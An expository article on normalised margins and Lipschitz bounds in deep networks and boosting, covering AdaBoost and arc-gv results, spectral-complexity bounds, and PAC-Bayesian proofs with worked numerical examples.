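# Normalised margins and Lipschitz estimates in deep networks: when they predict generalisation and when they fail

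## What a normalised margin is

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this by computing a score for each class and picking the class with the highest score. The network's margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the network classifies the example correctly and negative when it does not. A normalised margin is the margin divided by a measure of the network's scale, usually an upper bound on how much the network can stretch the distance between two inputs.

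Researchers are interested in normalised margins because they can compute them from the training data alone. If the margins tracked performance on new data, a developer could use them to decide when to stop training, or which of several networks to keep, without setting aside labelled examples for a test. The margins do track it in some networks, but in others they keep improving while performance on new data gets worse.

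### Errors and margins

Training adjusts a network's weights to fit a set of labelled examples. The training error is the share of those examples that the network misclassifies, and the test error is the share of new examples from the same source that it misclassifies. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. A network overfits when further training lowers its training error but raises its test error.

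Training error alone is a poor guide to test error, because large networks can reach zero training error on almost any data. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, recounts the best-known demonstration, which used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. A network that reaches zero training error on these images and does well on new ones will also reach zero training error when every label is replaced with a random one, but it then does no better than chance on the test set.

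The margin distribution is the distribution of a network's margins over a data set. It carries more information than a count of mistakes, since two networks with no training errors can have very different margin distributions. The margin error at γ, which summarises the distribution, is the share of examples whose normalised margin is at most γ. At γ = 0 it is the ordinary error, if ties count as mistakes. At larger γ it also counts examples that the network classifies correctly by no more than γ.

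### How far a network can stretch a distance

The usual divisor comes from the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. If f(u) is the list of scores at input u, the constant is the smallest L for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v, with ordinary Euclidean distance on both sides. Nobody can read L off the weights of a large network, but a bound on it follows from looking at one layer at a time.

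A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector (the bias) and applies an activation function. The most common activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The spectral norm of W, written s, is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and it equals W's largest singular value.

Suppose two inputs u and v reach this layer. The bias cancels in the difference, so just before the activation the two results lie ‖W(u − v)‖ apart, which is at most s · ‖u − v‖. ReLU cannot increase that distance. Two positive numbers stay as far apart as they were, two negative numbers both become zero, and a pair with one number on each side of zero moves closer together. The whole layer therefore stretches distances by at most s. Its outputs are the inputs of the next layer, which stretches them by at most its own spectral norm, and so on up to the scores.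 For a network of k layers this gives

L ≤ s₁ · s₂ · … · sₖ.

The right-hand side is the norm product. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state the bound for any chain of fully connected or convolutional layers whose activation functions never increase the distance between two inputs. A convolution is also a linear map, though its spectral norm is harder to compute. The bound does not apply to transformers, the architecture behind language models, because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, as Luo and colleagues note.

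### A network small enough to check by hand

As an example, one small network has two inputs, two hidden units, two classes and no biases. Its first weight matrix, diag(2, 1), doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The network then applies ReLU, followed by a second weight matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

At the input (1, 0.5) the first layer produces (2, 0.5). ReLU changes nothing, since both numbers are positive. The scores are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. If the first class is correct, the margin is 3. Both matrices have spectral norm 2, so the norm product is 4 and the normalised margin is 3/4 = 0.75.

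The true Lipschitz constant is smaller than 4. A ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs where the same hidden units are active, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among those linear pieces. With both units active, the two matrices multiply to give one with rows (2, −1) and (−2, 1), whose spectral norm is √10, about 3.16. The norm is √8 with only the first unit active and √2 with only the second, so L = √10. The product overstates L because the first layer stretches most along (1, 0) and the second along (1, −1), so no input difference is stretched by the maximum factor in both layers.

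The mismatch is much larger in realistic networks. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, compared their layer-by-layer bound with the steepest gradient they found in the same network. For a network trained without regularisation, the bound was about 40 times larger. The steepest gradient found can underestimate the true Lipschitz constant, so part of that factor may come from an incomplete search.

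### Why raw margins say little

Multiplying every weight in the last layer of the small network by 10 changes the scores at (1, 0.5) to 15 and −15, and the margin to 30. Every other margin also grows tenfold, but no prediction changes. (In a network with biases, the last layer's biases must also be multiplied by 10.) A margin of 30 is therefore not evidence of a better classifier than a margin of 3.

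This matters because training changes the scale of the weights. Most classifiers learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss. The network converts its scores into probabilities, and the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct class. With two classes, this equals ln(1 + e^(−margin)). At the input (1, 0.5), the loss is about 0.049 before the multiplication and about 10⁻¹³ after it. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the scores always lowers the training loss further, and no finite set of weights reaches the minimum.

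Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow in the simplest case, a linear classifier on data that some linear classifier can separate without error. After t steps of gradient descent, the weight vector is roughly log t times a fixed vector, whose direction makes the smallest margin as large as possible relative to the length of the weight vector. The weights keep growing, but slowly, and roughly double between a thousand steps and a million. The training loss falls like 1/t, but the normalised margin approaches its maximum only at the rate 1/log t, so it can still be improving long after the loss has become negligible. The paper also proves the same logarithmic growth for cross-entropy with more than two classes.

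Their theorems apply to deep networks only in restricted cases, for instance when training changes a single layer, but the growth also occurs in ordinary training. In a convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10, the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) to 27.5 after 4,000. Over the same period, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the cross-entropy loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

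That combination arises because the loss on a misclassified example grows with the scale of the scores. A misclassified example with margin −3 has a loss of about 3, and multiplying the scores by 10 raises the loss to about 30 without changing the prediction. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) generalises the argument by splitting a network's scores into a direction and a scale. Late in training, uniform growth in scale widens the gap between held-out and training loss while every prediction stays the same. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that once training accuracy reaches 100%, gradient updates mostly scale the scores in this way without moving the boundary between the classes.

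Dividing the margin by the norm product removes the effect of rescaling. In the small network, making the last layer ten times larger raises the margin from 3 to 30 and the norm product from 4 to 40, so the normalised margin stays at 0.75. Normalised margins from epoch 50 and epoch 4,000 are therefore at least on the same scale.

Even after the division, a normalised margin depends partly on how the weights express a function. In the small network, halving the weight that enters the first hidden unit and doubling the two weights that leave it does not change the scores, because ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number. But the first matrix is now the identity, with spectral norm 1, and the second has rows (2, −1) and (−2, 1), with spectral norm √10, so the normalised margin at (1, 0.5) rises from 0.75 to about 0.95. Only the network's true Lipschitz constant would be free of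 this dependence.

### Margins as distances

The ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant has a geometric reading. If an input moves by a distance d, the list of scores moves by at most L · d. The gap between two of the scores closes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, and in that case it shrinks by √2 times the distance the scores have moved. Hence, as Tsuzuku and colleagues prove, no change of the input shorter than

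margin / (√2 · L)

can flip the predicted class of a correctly classified example.

In the small network, where L = √10, this comes to about 0.67. The guarantee happens to be exact here, because the nearest input at which the two scores tie, (0.4, 0.8), is 0.67 away from (1, 0.5). Using the norm product instead of L reduces the guaranteed distance to 0.53. The guarantee is still valid, because overestimating L can only make that distance smaller.

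*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows that a raw margin is a poor measure of this distance. On one CIFAR-10 image, a standard 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, yet a change to the pixels of length about 0.07 reduced it to zero. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a guaranteed distance of about 0.24 around the same image.

### From training margins to test error

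When an example is far from the decision boundary, small changes to it don't change its predicted class. There is a separate theoretical argument that a large distance should also make the network more accurate on new examples, based on a bound from statistical learning theory. The bound depends mainly on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs on a sample.

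We compute the Rademacher complexity R of a class from n examples z₁, …, zₙ by tossing a fair coin for each to get a sign εᵢ of +1 or −1. We then find the largest average of εᵢ · g(zᵢ) over all functions g in the class, which measures how well their outputs can agree with the signs. R is the expected value of this maximum over all coin tosses. R is 0 for a class with a single function, while it is at least c for a class that can produce +c or −c on the examples in any pattern. Doubling every function's outputs doubles R, so R depends on scale in the same way as the raw margin.

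Fix a threshold γ > 0 and a class of networks, and let R be the complexity of the margins that those networks produce. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples, every network in the class satisfies

test error ≤ training margin error at γ + (2/γ) · R + 3 · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

For now, γ is in the same units as the margins of the class, whether or not they are normalised. The last term allows for an unrepresentative training sample and is small in practice, about 0.018 with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05. A larger γ shrinks the complexity term but makes more training examples count as margin errors. The bound is most favourable when a network classifies most of its training examples correctly by a wide margin.

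The proof replaces the count of mistakes with a smoother quantity, the ramp loss, which is 1 for margins of zero or below, falls linearly to 0 at margin γ, and is 0 for larger margins. The ramp loss is at least the ordinary error and at most the margin error at γ, so it is enough to show that its average on the training set is close to its expected value on new data.

For a network fixed before the data are drawn, this is the law of large numbers. But training uses the data to choose the network, so the argument has to cover every network in the class at once. It compares the sample with a second one of the same size, which stands in for new data. Both samples come from the same source, so tossing a coin to decide whether to swap their i-th examples doesn't change the probabilities. Those coin tosses are the random signs, and the worst gap over the class is on average at most twice the Rademacher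 complexity of the losses. Since the ramp has slope 1/γ, that complexity is at most R/γ, which gives the middle term.

Nagarajan shows that if one treats the complexity term as fixed and ignores the scale of the weights, multiplying the last layer and γ by the same large number shrinks the term towards zero without changing the network's test error. This misapplies the theorem, because a class that contains every rescaled copy of a network has unlimited complexity. Dividing each network by its norm product first solves the problem. All the rescaled copies then become the same network, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and γ becomes a threshold on normalised margins. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, start from a multiclass version of the bound and derive a finer divisor, the spectral complexity, which multiplies the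 norm product by a correction for the size of the weights.

For one architecture on one data set, R is now a fixed number, so between two epochs only the training margin error changes. We might therefore hope to use training margins to detect when test error starts to rise. But the inequality is useful only if R is small enough. If the normalised networks can give the training examples margins of +γ/2 or −γ/2 in any pattern, then R is at least γ/2, the complexity term alone is at least 1, and the inequality holds for any classifier, however bad.

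The constants in such bounds are usually far too large to give a realistic error rate, so experimenters mostly test whether normalised margins and test error rise and fall together. They measure this by rank correlation, which compares the order of a set of networks or epochs on the two quantities and runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that have the same order on both quantities minus the share that have opposite orders.

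## Boosted decision trees with larger margins and more test errors

The first serious counterexample to the margin explanation of generalisation came from boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one by a weighted vote. In 1999 the statistician Leo Breiman built combined classifiers that had larger margins on the training data but made more mistakes on new data.

### How AdaBoost works

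AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, is the best-known boosting algorithm. It usually combines decision trees, each of which classifies an example by a sequence of simple tests, such as whether a measurement exceeds some threshold. With two classes it works as follows:

1. Give each of the n training examples the weight 1/n.
2. Train a small tree on the weighted examples, and let ε be the total weight of those it misclassifies.
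3. Give the tree a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), so that more accurate trees count for more.
4. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by e^α and every other weight by e^(−α), then rescale the weights to sum to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for as many rounds as desired. The combined classifier picks the class with the larger total vote.

A tree with ε = 0.2, for example, gets a vote of about 0.69. Step 4 doubles the weights of the examples the tree got wrong and halves the rest, which leaves the two groups with equal total weight. On the new weights this tree is no better than chance, so the next tree has to be different.

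Boosting often doesn't overfit even after many rounds, although each round makes the combined classifier larger. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) ran AdaBoost on a standard data set of the 26 letters of the alphabet, where a single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds, the combined classifier made no training errors and had a test error of 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds, it contained more than two million tree nodes, and its test error had fallen to 3.1%. Training error can't account for the later improvement, since it was already zero.

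### Why margins seemed to explain it

In a vote, a class's score is the sum of the votes for it. Dividing the margin by the total vote, as one divides by the norm product in a neural network, gives a normalised margin between −1 and 1. With two classes, a normalised margin of 0.5 means that the correct class received three quarters of the vote.

Schapire and colleagues found that these margins kept growing after the training error reached zero. On the letter data, 7.7% of the training examples had a normalised margin below 0.5 after five rounds, and none did after 100. Step 4 causes this. In the two-class algorithm, an example's weight is always proportional to e^(−margin), where the margin is not divided by the total vote. AdaBoost therefore concentrates on the examples with the smallest margins, even when the vote already classifies them correctly.

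They also proved that, with high probability, every weighted vote satisfies

test error ≤ training margin error at γ + a term of order √(d / (nγ²)),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension of the trees, the largest number of examples that they can label in every possible way. The number of rounds does not appear.

The Rademacher bound, whose complexity term was (2/γ) · R, gives the same kind of term. A weighted average of trees cannot fit random signs better than the best single tree does, so R is the same for a vote of any size as for one tree, and is at most of order √(d/n).

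The original proof approximates the full vote with a committee of N trees, drawn at random with probability proportional to their share of the vote and then given equal weights. On an example with normalised margin γ, the committee's margin falls to γ/2 or below with probability at most e^(−Nγ²/8). A committee of a few times (ln n)/γ² trees is therefore enough to approximate the full vote on nearly all examples with margins above γ, even if the full vote has a thousand trees. The complexity term depends on the size of the committee and the variety of trees available to it.

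The bound is very loose. With a million possible trees, it becomes meaningful only when the training set has tens of thousands of examples. Schapire and colleagues offered it as a qualitative explanation of the error curves.

### Breiman's arc-gv

Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, proved a sharper bound that uses only the minimum margin, the smallest normalised margin of any training example. For a fixed set of possible trees and a minimum margin of γ, this bound is of order (ln n)/(nγ²), roughly the square of the corresponding term in the earlier bound. If the theory was a good guide to test error, an algorithm that maximised the minimum margin should have had lower test error than AdaBoost.

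Breiman's algorithm, arc-gv, differs from AdaBoost only in how it sets the votes. Let e = 1 − 2ε be the edge of a tree, meaning the weight it classifies correctly minus the weight it misclassifies. AdaBoost's vote is then ½ ln((1 + e)/(1 − e)), which is the formula in step 3 rewritten. Arc-gv uses

½ ln((1 + e)/(1 − e)) − ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the minimum margin of the combined classifier so far. For a tree with ε = 0.2, AdaBoost's vote is always 0.69. Arc-gv's is also 0.69 when ρ = 0, but only 0.14 when ρ = 0.5, and a tree gets a positive vote only if its edge exceeds ρ. If the edges are large enough, the minimum margin converges to the largest possible value.

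Breiman ran both algorithms for 100 rounds with trees of 16 leaves (a leaf is an endpoint where the tree outputs a class). *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* (Reyzin and Schapire, 2006) recounts that arc-gv's margins were larger across the whole distribution, yet its test error was higher in almost every case. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete". This combination of larger training margins and higher test error is called Breiman's dilemma, and it also occurs in wide neural networks.

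Schapire and colleagues replied that one of Breiman's data sets, with 351 examples, was far too small for their bound to apply. This reply defends their theorem better than the margin explanation of AdaBoost's success, because the bound is also too loose to predict error rates where AdaBoost succeeds.

### Deeper trees

Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiment on five data sets, again with 16-leaf trees. They needed 500 rounds before arc-gv's margins became clearly larger. The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data, with AdaBoost first and arc-gv second in each pair. A tree's depth is the largest number of tests between its root and a leaf.

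| Data set | Test error (%) | Minimum margin | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Their explanation is in the last column. Breiman had fixed the number of leaves to keep the trees equally complex, but trees with 16 leaves can still differ greatly in shape. Only one shape has depth 4, while about 9.7 million are possible if depth is unlimited. A deep tree can also use a long chain of tests to single out a few training examples, which makes it more likely to overfit. The gap between the individual trees' test and training errors was larger for arc-gv on all five data sets, though never by more than one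 percentage point.

On this account, arc-gv increased both the margins and the complexity of the trees, which lowered the margin term of the bound but raised the complexity term. Larger margins lower the bound if the complexity term stays the same, but an algorithm that maximises margins can increase that term.

The evidence for this account is uneven. Both algorithms chose from the same class of 16-leaf trees, so d for that class was the same. The theorem would give AdaBoost a smaller d only if all its trees stayed within a lower depth limit, but Reyzin and Schapire measured average depths. The evidence is also stronger on some data sets than on others. On breast cancer, the test errors correspond to 17 mistakes for AdaBoost and 21 for arc-gv over ten test sets of 69 examples each. On the digits 1 and 7, with 5,000 test images in each split, arc-gv made almost twice as many errors as AdaBoost,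 although their trees had nearly the same depth.

Their second experiment used decision stumps, which are trees with a single test and two leaves, so neither algorithm could choose deeper trees. After 100 rounds, arc-gv had a larger minimum margin than AdaBoost on three of the five data sets, but a much smaller average margin on all five (0.07 against 0.27 on breast cancer). AdaBoost had the lower test error on four, mostly by a small amount, such as 6.28% against 6.38% on the digits 4 and 9. This is compatible with the bound of Schapire and colleagues, in which γ can be well above the minimum margin as long as few examples have margins below γ.

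The most direct test would use base classifiers of fixed complexity that still give arc-gv larger margins overall. The margin explanation predicts that arc-gv would then have the lower test error. Reyzin and Schapire found no such base classifiers and left open whether any exist.

### Bounds from the whole margin distribution

A 1998 experiment by Grove and Schuurmans separates the effect of the minimum margin from that of tree complexity more cleanly. As Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues describe in *A Refined Margin Analysis for Boosting Algorithms via Equilibrium Margin* (2011), Grove and Schuurmans kept the trees AdaBoost had produced and recomputed only their voting weights to make the minimum margin as large as possible. The new weights always gave a larger minimum margin, but on most data sets they also gave a higher test error. Tree depth can't explain this, since the trees were identical.

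Wang and colleagues replaced the minimum margin with a quantile margin, the value that a share q of the training examples do not exceed. Their bound uses the q that makes it lowest. Breiman's minimum margin corresponds to q = 0, and they prove that their bound is always sharper than his. In their experiments, AdaBoost usually had both a larger margin at the best q and a lower test error than the recomputed vote.

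Gao and Zhou (2013), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, obtained a sharper bound than Breiman's from the same quantities that Schapire and colleagues had used. Let M be the training margin error at γ, and let c be (ln n)(ln H)/(nγ²), where H is the number of possible trees. Leaving out constants and the allowance for an unlucky sample, their bound is

test error ≤ M + √(M · c) + c.

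The bound reduces to c, which is Breiman's rate, when no training example has a margin below γ. If M is a sizeable fraction, the square-root term dominates, as in the 1998 bound. Breiman's sharper bound is therefore no longer a reason to prefer the minimum margin to the whole margin distribution.

*Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) reduced the logarithm under the square root and so matched a known lower bound up to a constant factor. For finite sets of base classifiers, these quantities alone cannot give a substantially better bound, except perhaps for extremely large samples.

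For AdaBoost itself, Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, settled the worst case. Suppose that every tree's weighted error is at most ½ − a. After (ln n)/a² rounds, every training example has a normalised margin above a/2, and the test error is at most of order

(d / (na²)) · ln(na² / d),

again leaving out the allowance for an unlucky sample. Earlier work had constructed data on which AdaBoost does no better than this. Other methods avoid the logarithm: *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) shows that a majority vote of three large-margin classifiers reaches the best possible expected error.

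A bound of this kind is tight if some data distribution, often an artificial one, makes the error as large as the bound allows. A tight bound does not determine which of two voting classifiers will do better on a particular real data set.

### Smaller margins and fewer errors

*Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) reports a case in which tree depth cannot explain why the classifier with larger margins made more test errors. The paper compares AdaBoost with LightGBM, a widely used boosting program whose trees output real numbers instead of a vote for one class. On Forest Cover, a data set of about 495,000 examples, LightGBM's mean normalised margin after 200 rounds was 0.028, against 0.170 for AdaBoost, and its trees were deeper on average (13.9 against 12.4). Both differences favour AdaBoost, yet LightGBM had the lower test error (2.91%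 against 3.31%). With large trees, LightGBM also had the smaller mean margin and the lower test error on the three other data sets tested.

They traced the small margins to the outputs of the individual trees. After rescaling so that each tree's largest output has size 1, nearly all of LightGBM's outputs are close to zero, and only about one in 5,000 is larger than 0.95. Suppose the first tree correctly outputs 1 for an example, and the next 99 trees, with the same voting weight, output 0. The normalised margin falls from 1 to 0.01 although no tree has voted against the prediction, and the factor 1/γ² in the bound grows by a factor of 10,000.

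Grønlund and colleagues proved a refined bound that replaces 1/γ² with the larger of v/γ² and 1/γ, where v measures how far the outputs of individual trees spread around the output of the whole vote. When the spread is small, a smaller random sample of trees is enough to approximate the vote. On Forest Cover, v was 0.025 for LightGBM and 0.969 for AdaBoost. At their mean margins, the old factor is about 1,280 for LightGBM and 35 for AdaBoost, while the refined factor is about 36 and 34. Over the whole margin distribution, the refined factor is slightly better for LightGBM, which agrees with the test errors. Because they designed the bound after seeing how small LightGBM's outputs were, they repeated the comparison on the other three data sets, and v was again much smaller for LightGBM. They say this is a possible explanation but not final proof.

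## AlexNet on true and random labels, and the bound behind the comparison

In boosting, dividing margins by the total vote puts different classifiers on one scale. Deep networks have no total vote, so in 2017 Bartlett and colleagues proposed dividing a network's margins by its spectral complexity instead. They mainly tested whether normalised margins can distinguish a network trained on true labels from one that has memorised random labels, which training error cannot do.

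### Margins on true and random labels

They trained a version of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. They removed all regularisation, including weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's outputs during training). They used plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples, with a step size of 0.01. They kept these settings for every data set, so differences in tuning can't explain the results.

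On CIFAR-10, the raw margins at the end of training had similar distributions for true and random labels. Dividing by the spectral complexity separated the two, and the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. Since the images were the same and the raw margins were similar, the separation comes from the divisor. The network that memorised random labels had a larger spectral complexity. (Later experimenters reversed this ordering by controlling the normalised margins directly.)

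Unlike the overall length of the weight vector, the norm product alone followed the generalisation gap during training. The norm product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. The distributions of normalised margins also stabilised while the weights continued to grow, as expected if late training mostly rescales the scores.

Margins on other data sets followed a similar pattern. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which many methods reach about 1% test error, the normalised margins were far larger than on CIFAR-10. With random labels, the MNIST margins fell below those for correctly labelled CIFAR-10 and slightly below those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Margins on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, were about as small as those on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay at various strengths did not visibly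 change the margins, which is consistent with its small effect on test error.

These orderings match the difficulty of the tasks only roughly. A network trained on random labels cannot beat chance on new images, while one trained on CIFAR-100 can do far better than chance, yet the two had nearly the same margins. A reviewer asked Bartlett and colleagues to compare test accuracy with normalised margins across several architectures. They replied that spectral complexity allows such comparisons, but their published experiments use only AlexNet.

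They also added random noise to individual images. This changed the predicted class in 5.86% of cases for the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins, and in 0.04% of cases for images with large margins. The result supports a link between margins and robustness, but it does not test the normalisation, because all of a network's margins are divided by the same number and raw margins would pick out the same 100 images.

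### The theorem and its divisor

The theorem applies to networks of k layers without biases, whose activations map zero to zero. Let sᵢ be the spectral norm of the weight matrix Wᵢ of layer i. For each layer, choose a reference matrix Mᵢ before seeing the data, subtract it from Wᵢ, and add up the lengths of the rows of the difference to get bᵢ. Each row of Wᵢ holds the weights that enter one unit. If the activations stretch nothing, the spectral complexity is

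C = s₁ · s₂ · … · sₖ · [(b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (bₖ/sₖ)^(2/3)]^(3/2).

The first part is the norm product, and the part in brackets, with its exponent, is the correction factor. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples, every such network and every γ > 0 satisfy

test error ≤ training margin error at γ + a term of order ‖X‖ · C · (ln h) / (γn) + a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n),

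up to further logarithmic factors. Here γ is a threshold on raw margins, h is the largest number of inputs or outputs of any layer, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. If every input has length r, then ‖X‖/n equals r/√n. The complexity term then shrinks like 1/√n provided that C/γ stays constant, although in practice C/γ can grow with the amount of data.

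The correction factor measures how widely each layer spreads its weights over its units. With Mᵢ = 0, the ratio bᵢ/sᵢ is 1 if only one unit has nonzero incoming weights. An h × h rotation matrix has spectral norm 1 and h rows of length 1, so its ratio is h. In the small network, where the first weight matrix is diag(2, 1) and the second has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the ratios are 1.5 and about 1.41. The correction factor is about 4.1 and the norm product is 4, so C is about 16.5.

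Bartlett and colleagues set the reference matrices to zero for AlexNet. For residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input, they recommend the identity matrix. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* that the initial weights are another common choice. The bound is then smaller for networks whose weights stay close to their initial values.

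Ledent and colleagues also show why the spectral norm was an improvement. Some earlier bounds multiplied the layers' Frobenius norms, each the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose each layer preserves lengths in ten directions and maps all others to zero. Its spectral norm is 1, but its Frobenius norm is √10. With eight such layers, the earlier bounds require on the order of 10⁸ training examples, whereas the product of the spectral norms is 1 at any depth.

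The plots in the 2017 paper use an earlier version of C, in which bᵢ was the sum of the absolute values of all entries of Wᵢ − Mᵢ (the ℓ1 norm). That sum is never smaller than the sum of the row lengths used in the final theorem, and can be much larger. Bartlett and colleagues ran variants of the experiments with the row lengths and with the Frobenius norm, and found negligible differences.

These plots divide each margin by C · ‖X‖/n, whereas other experiments divide by the norm product alone. During a single training run, ‖X‖/n is constant, so the two measures differ only through the correction factor. Between networks or data sets they can differ much more. If every layer is a rotation, going from 100 to 1,000 units per layer leaves the norm product at 1 but makes the correction factor, and therefore C, ten times larger, so the same margin divided by C is ten times smaller. With four times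 as many inputs of the same length, ‖X‖/n is half as large, so the plotted margins double even if the network is the same.

### From covers to the norm product

The proof bounds the Rademacher complexity of the class of networks whose sᵢ and bᵢ stay below fixed limits. This class is infinite, so the proof first approximates its outputs on the n training inputs with a finite list, called a cover. In a cover at scale ε, the outputs of every network in the class lie within distance ε of some entry.

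For a single layer, the output is the data multiplied by the weight matrix. This product is a weighted sum of simple pieces, each of which uses only one entry of the matrix, with a plus or minus sign. A layer with at most h inputs and h outputs has at most 2h² such pieces. In the boosting proof, a small random committee approximated the full vote, and the same idea works here. Some selection of N pieces, suitably scaled, approximates the layer's output to within b‖X‖/√N, where b is the limit on the summed row lengths. An error of ε therefore requires about b²‖X‖²/ε² pieces. Since there are at most (2h²)^N ways to select N pieces, the logarithm of the size of the cover is about

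(b²‖X‖²/ε²) · ln(2h²).

The second step extends the cover through the network. Each entry in the first layer's list becomes an input to the second layer, which needs its own cover, and so on up to the scores. The norm product arises here for two reasons. The inputs to layer i can be s₁ · … · sᵢ₋₁ times as large as the original data, which makes the layer harder to cover. An approximation error at layer i can also grow by a factor of sᵢ₊₁ · … · sₖ before it reaches the scores. The difficulty of covering layer i is therefore proportional to bᵢ times the product of the other layers' spectral norms, or bᵢ/sᵢ times the norm product.

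The exponents in C come from dividing the permitted error among the layers. If layer i gets a share αᵢ of the error, the logarithm of the size of the whole cover is proportional to the sum of (bᵢ/sᵢ)²/αᵢ². The shares that minimise this sum are proportional to (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3), and they reduce it to the square of the correction factor.

The third step converts covers into Rademacher complexity. How well a finite list of outputs can fit random signs grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length. Dudley's entropy integral adds up these contributions from coarse covers to fine ones. The total is of order ‖X‖ · C/n, up to logarithmic factors, and the slope of the ramp loss contributes the factor 1/γ. Bartlett and colleagues then apply the result to a grid of limits on the norms and on 1/γ, so the theorem holds for every network, not only those with norms below limits chosen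 in advance.

### Can the norm product be avoided?

Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower bound on Rademacher complexity. For the class of all ReLU networks with a single output, at least two units in each hidden layer, and a norm product of at most t, the complexity is at least a constant times ‖X‖ · t/n.

This is because the class contains many linear functions. To compute a linear function, the first layer computes the function's value and its negative. ReLU keeps whichever is positive, the middle layers pass the results on unchanged, and the last layer subtracts the second result from the first. The norm product of this network is only twice the length of the linear function's weight vector. Linear functions alone can fit random signs well enough to give the lower bound.

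An analysis of this whole class therefore can't replace the norm product with something substantially smaller, such as the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices. If the first layer has weights 1 and −1 and the second has weights 1 and 1, the product of the two matrices is zero, but with ReLU between them the network computes the absolute value of its input.

The lower bound matches the norm product but not the correction factor, which is about 22,600 for eight rotations of 1,000 numbers with Mᵢ = 0. This analysis therefore doesn't show whether the correction factor is necessary.

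### A proof that adds noise to the weights

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) obtained a similar bound by a simpler method in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*. PAC-Bayes theorems concern classifiers with random weights. One fixes a probability distribution over weights, the prior, before seeing the data, and adds random noise to the weights after training. The noisy network's expected test error then exceeds its expected training error by at most about √(D/n), where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from the prior.

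Neyshabur and colleagues use a Gaussian prior centred at zero and Gaussian noise, both with standard deviation σ. D is then at most the sum of the squared trained weights divided by 2σ². A larger σ therefore gives a better bound, as long as the noise doesn't change the network's outputs too much.

The margin determines how much noise is tolerable. If the noise changes every score by less than γ/4, the difference between two scores changes by less than γ/2. An example with a margin above γ is then still correctly classified, with a margin above γ/2, and the guarantee carries over to the network without noise. Let uᵢ be the spectral norm of the noise in layer i, and let B be the largest length of an input. If each uᵢ is at most sᵢ/k, the scores change by at most

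e · B · (s₁ · … · sₖ) · (u₁/s₁ + … + uₖ/sₖ).

The larger the norm product, the less noise the network tolerates. In a layer of h units, uᵢ is of order σ√h, up to a logarithmic factor. With the largest σ that satisfies the condition, the complexity term of the bound is of order

(B / (γ√n)) · (s₁ · … · sₖ) · k · √(h · (F₁²/s₁² + … + Fₖ²/sₖ²)),

again up to logarithmic factors, where Fᵢ is the Frobenius norm of layer i.

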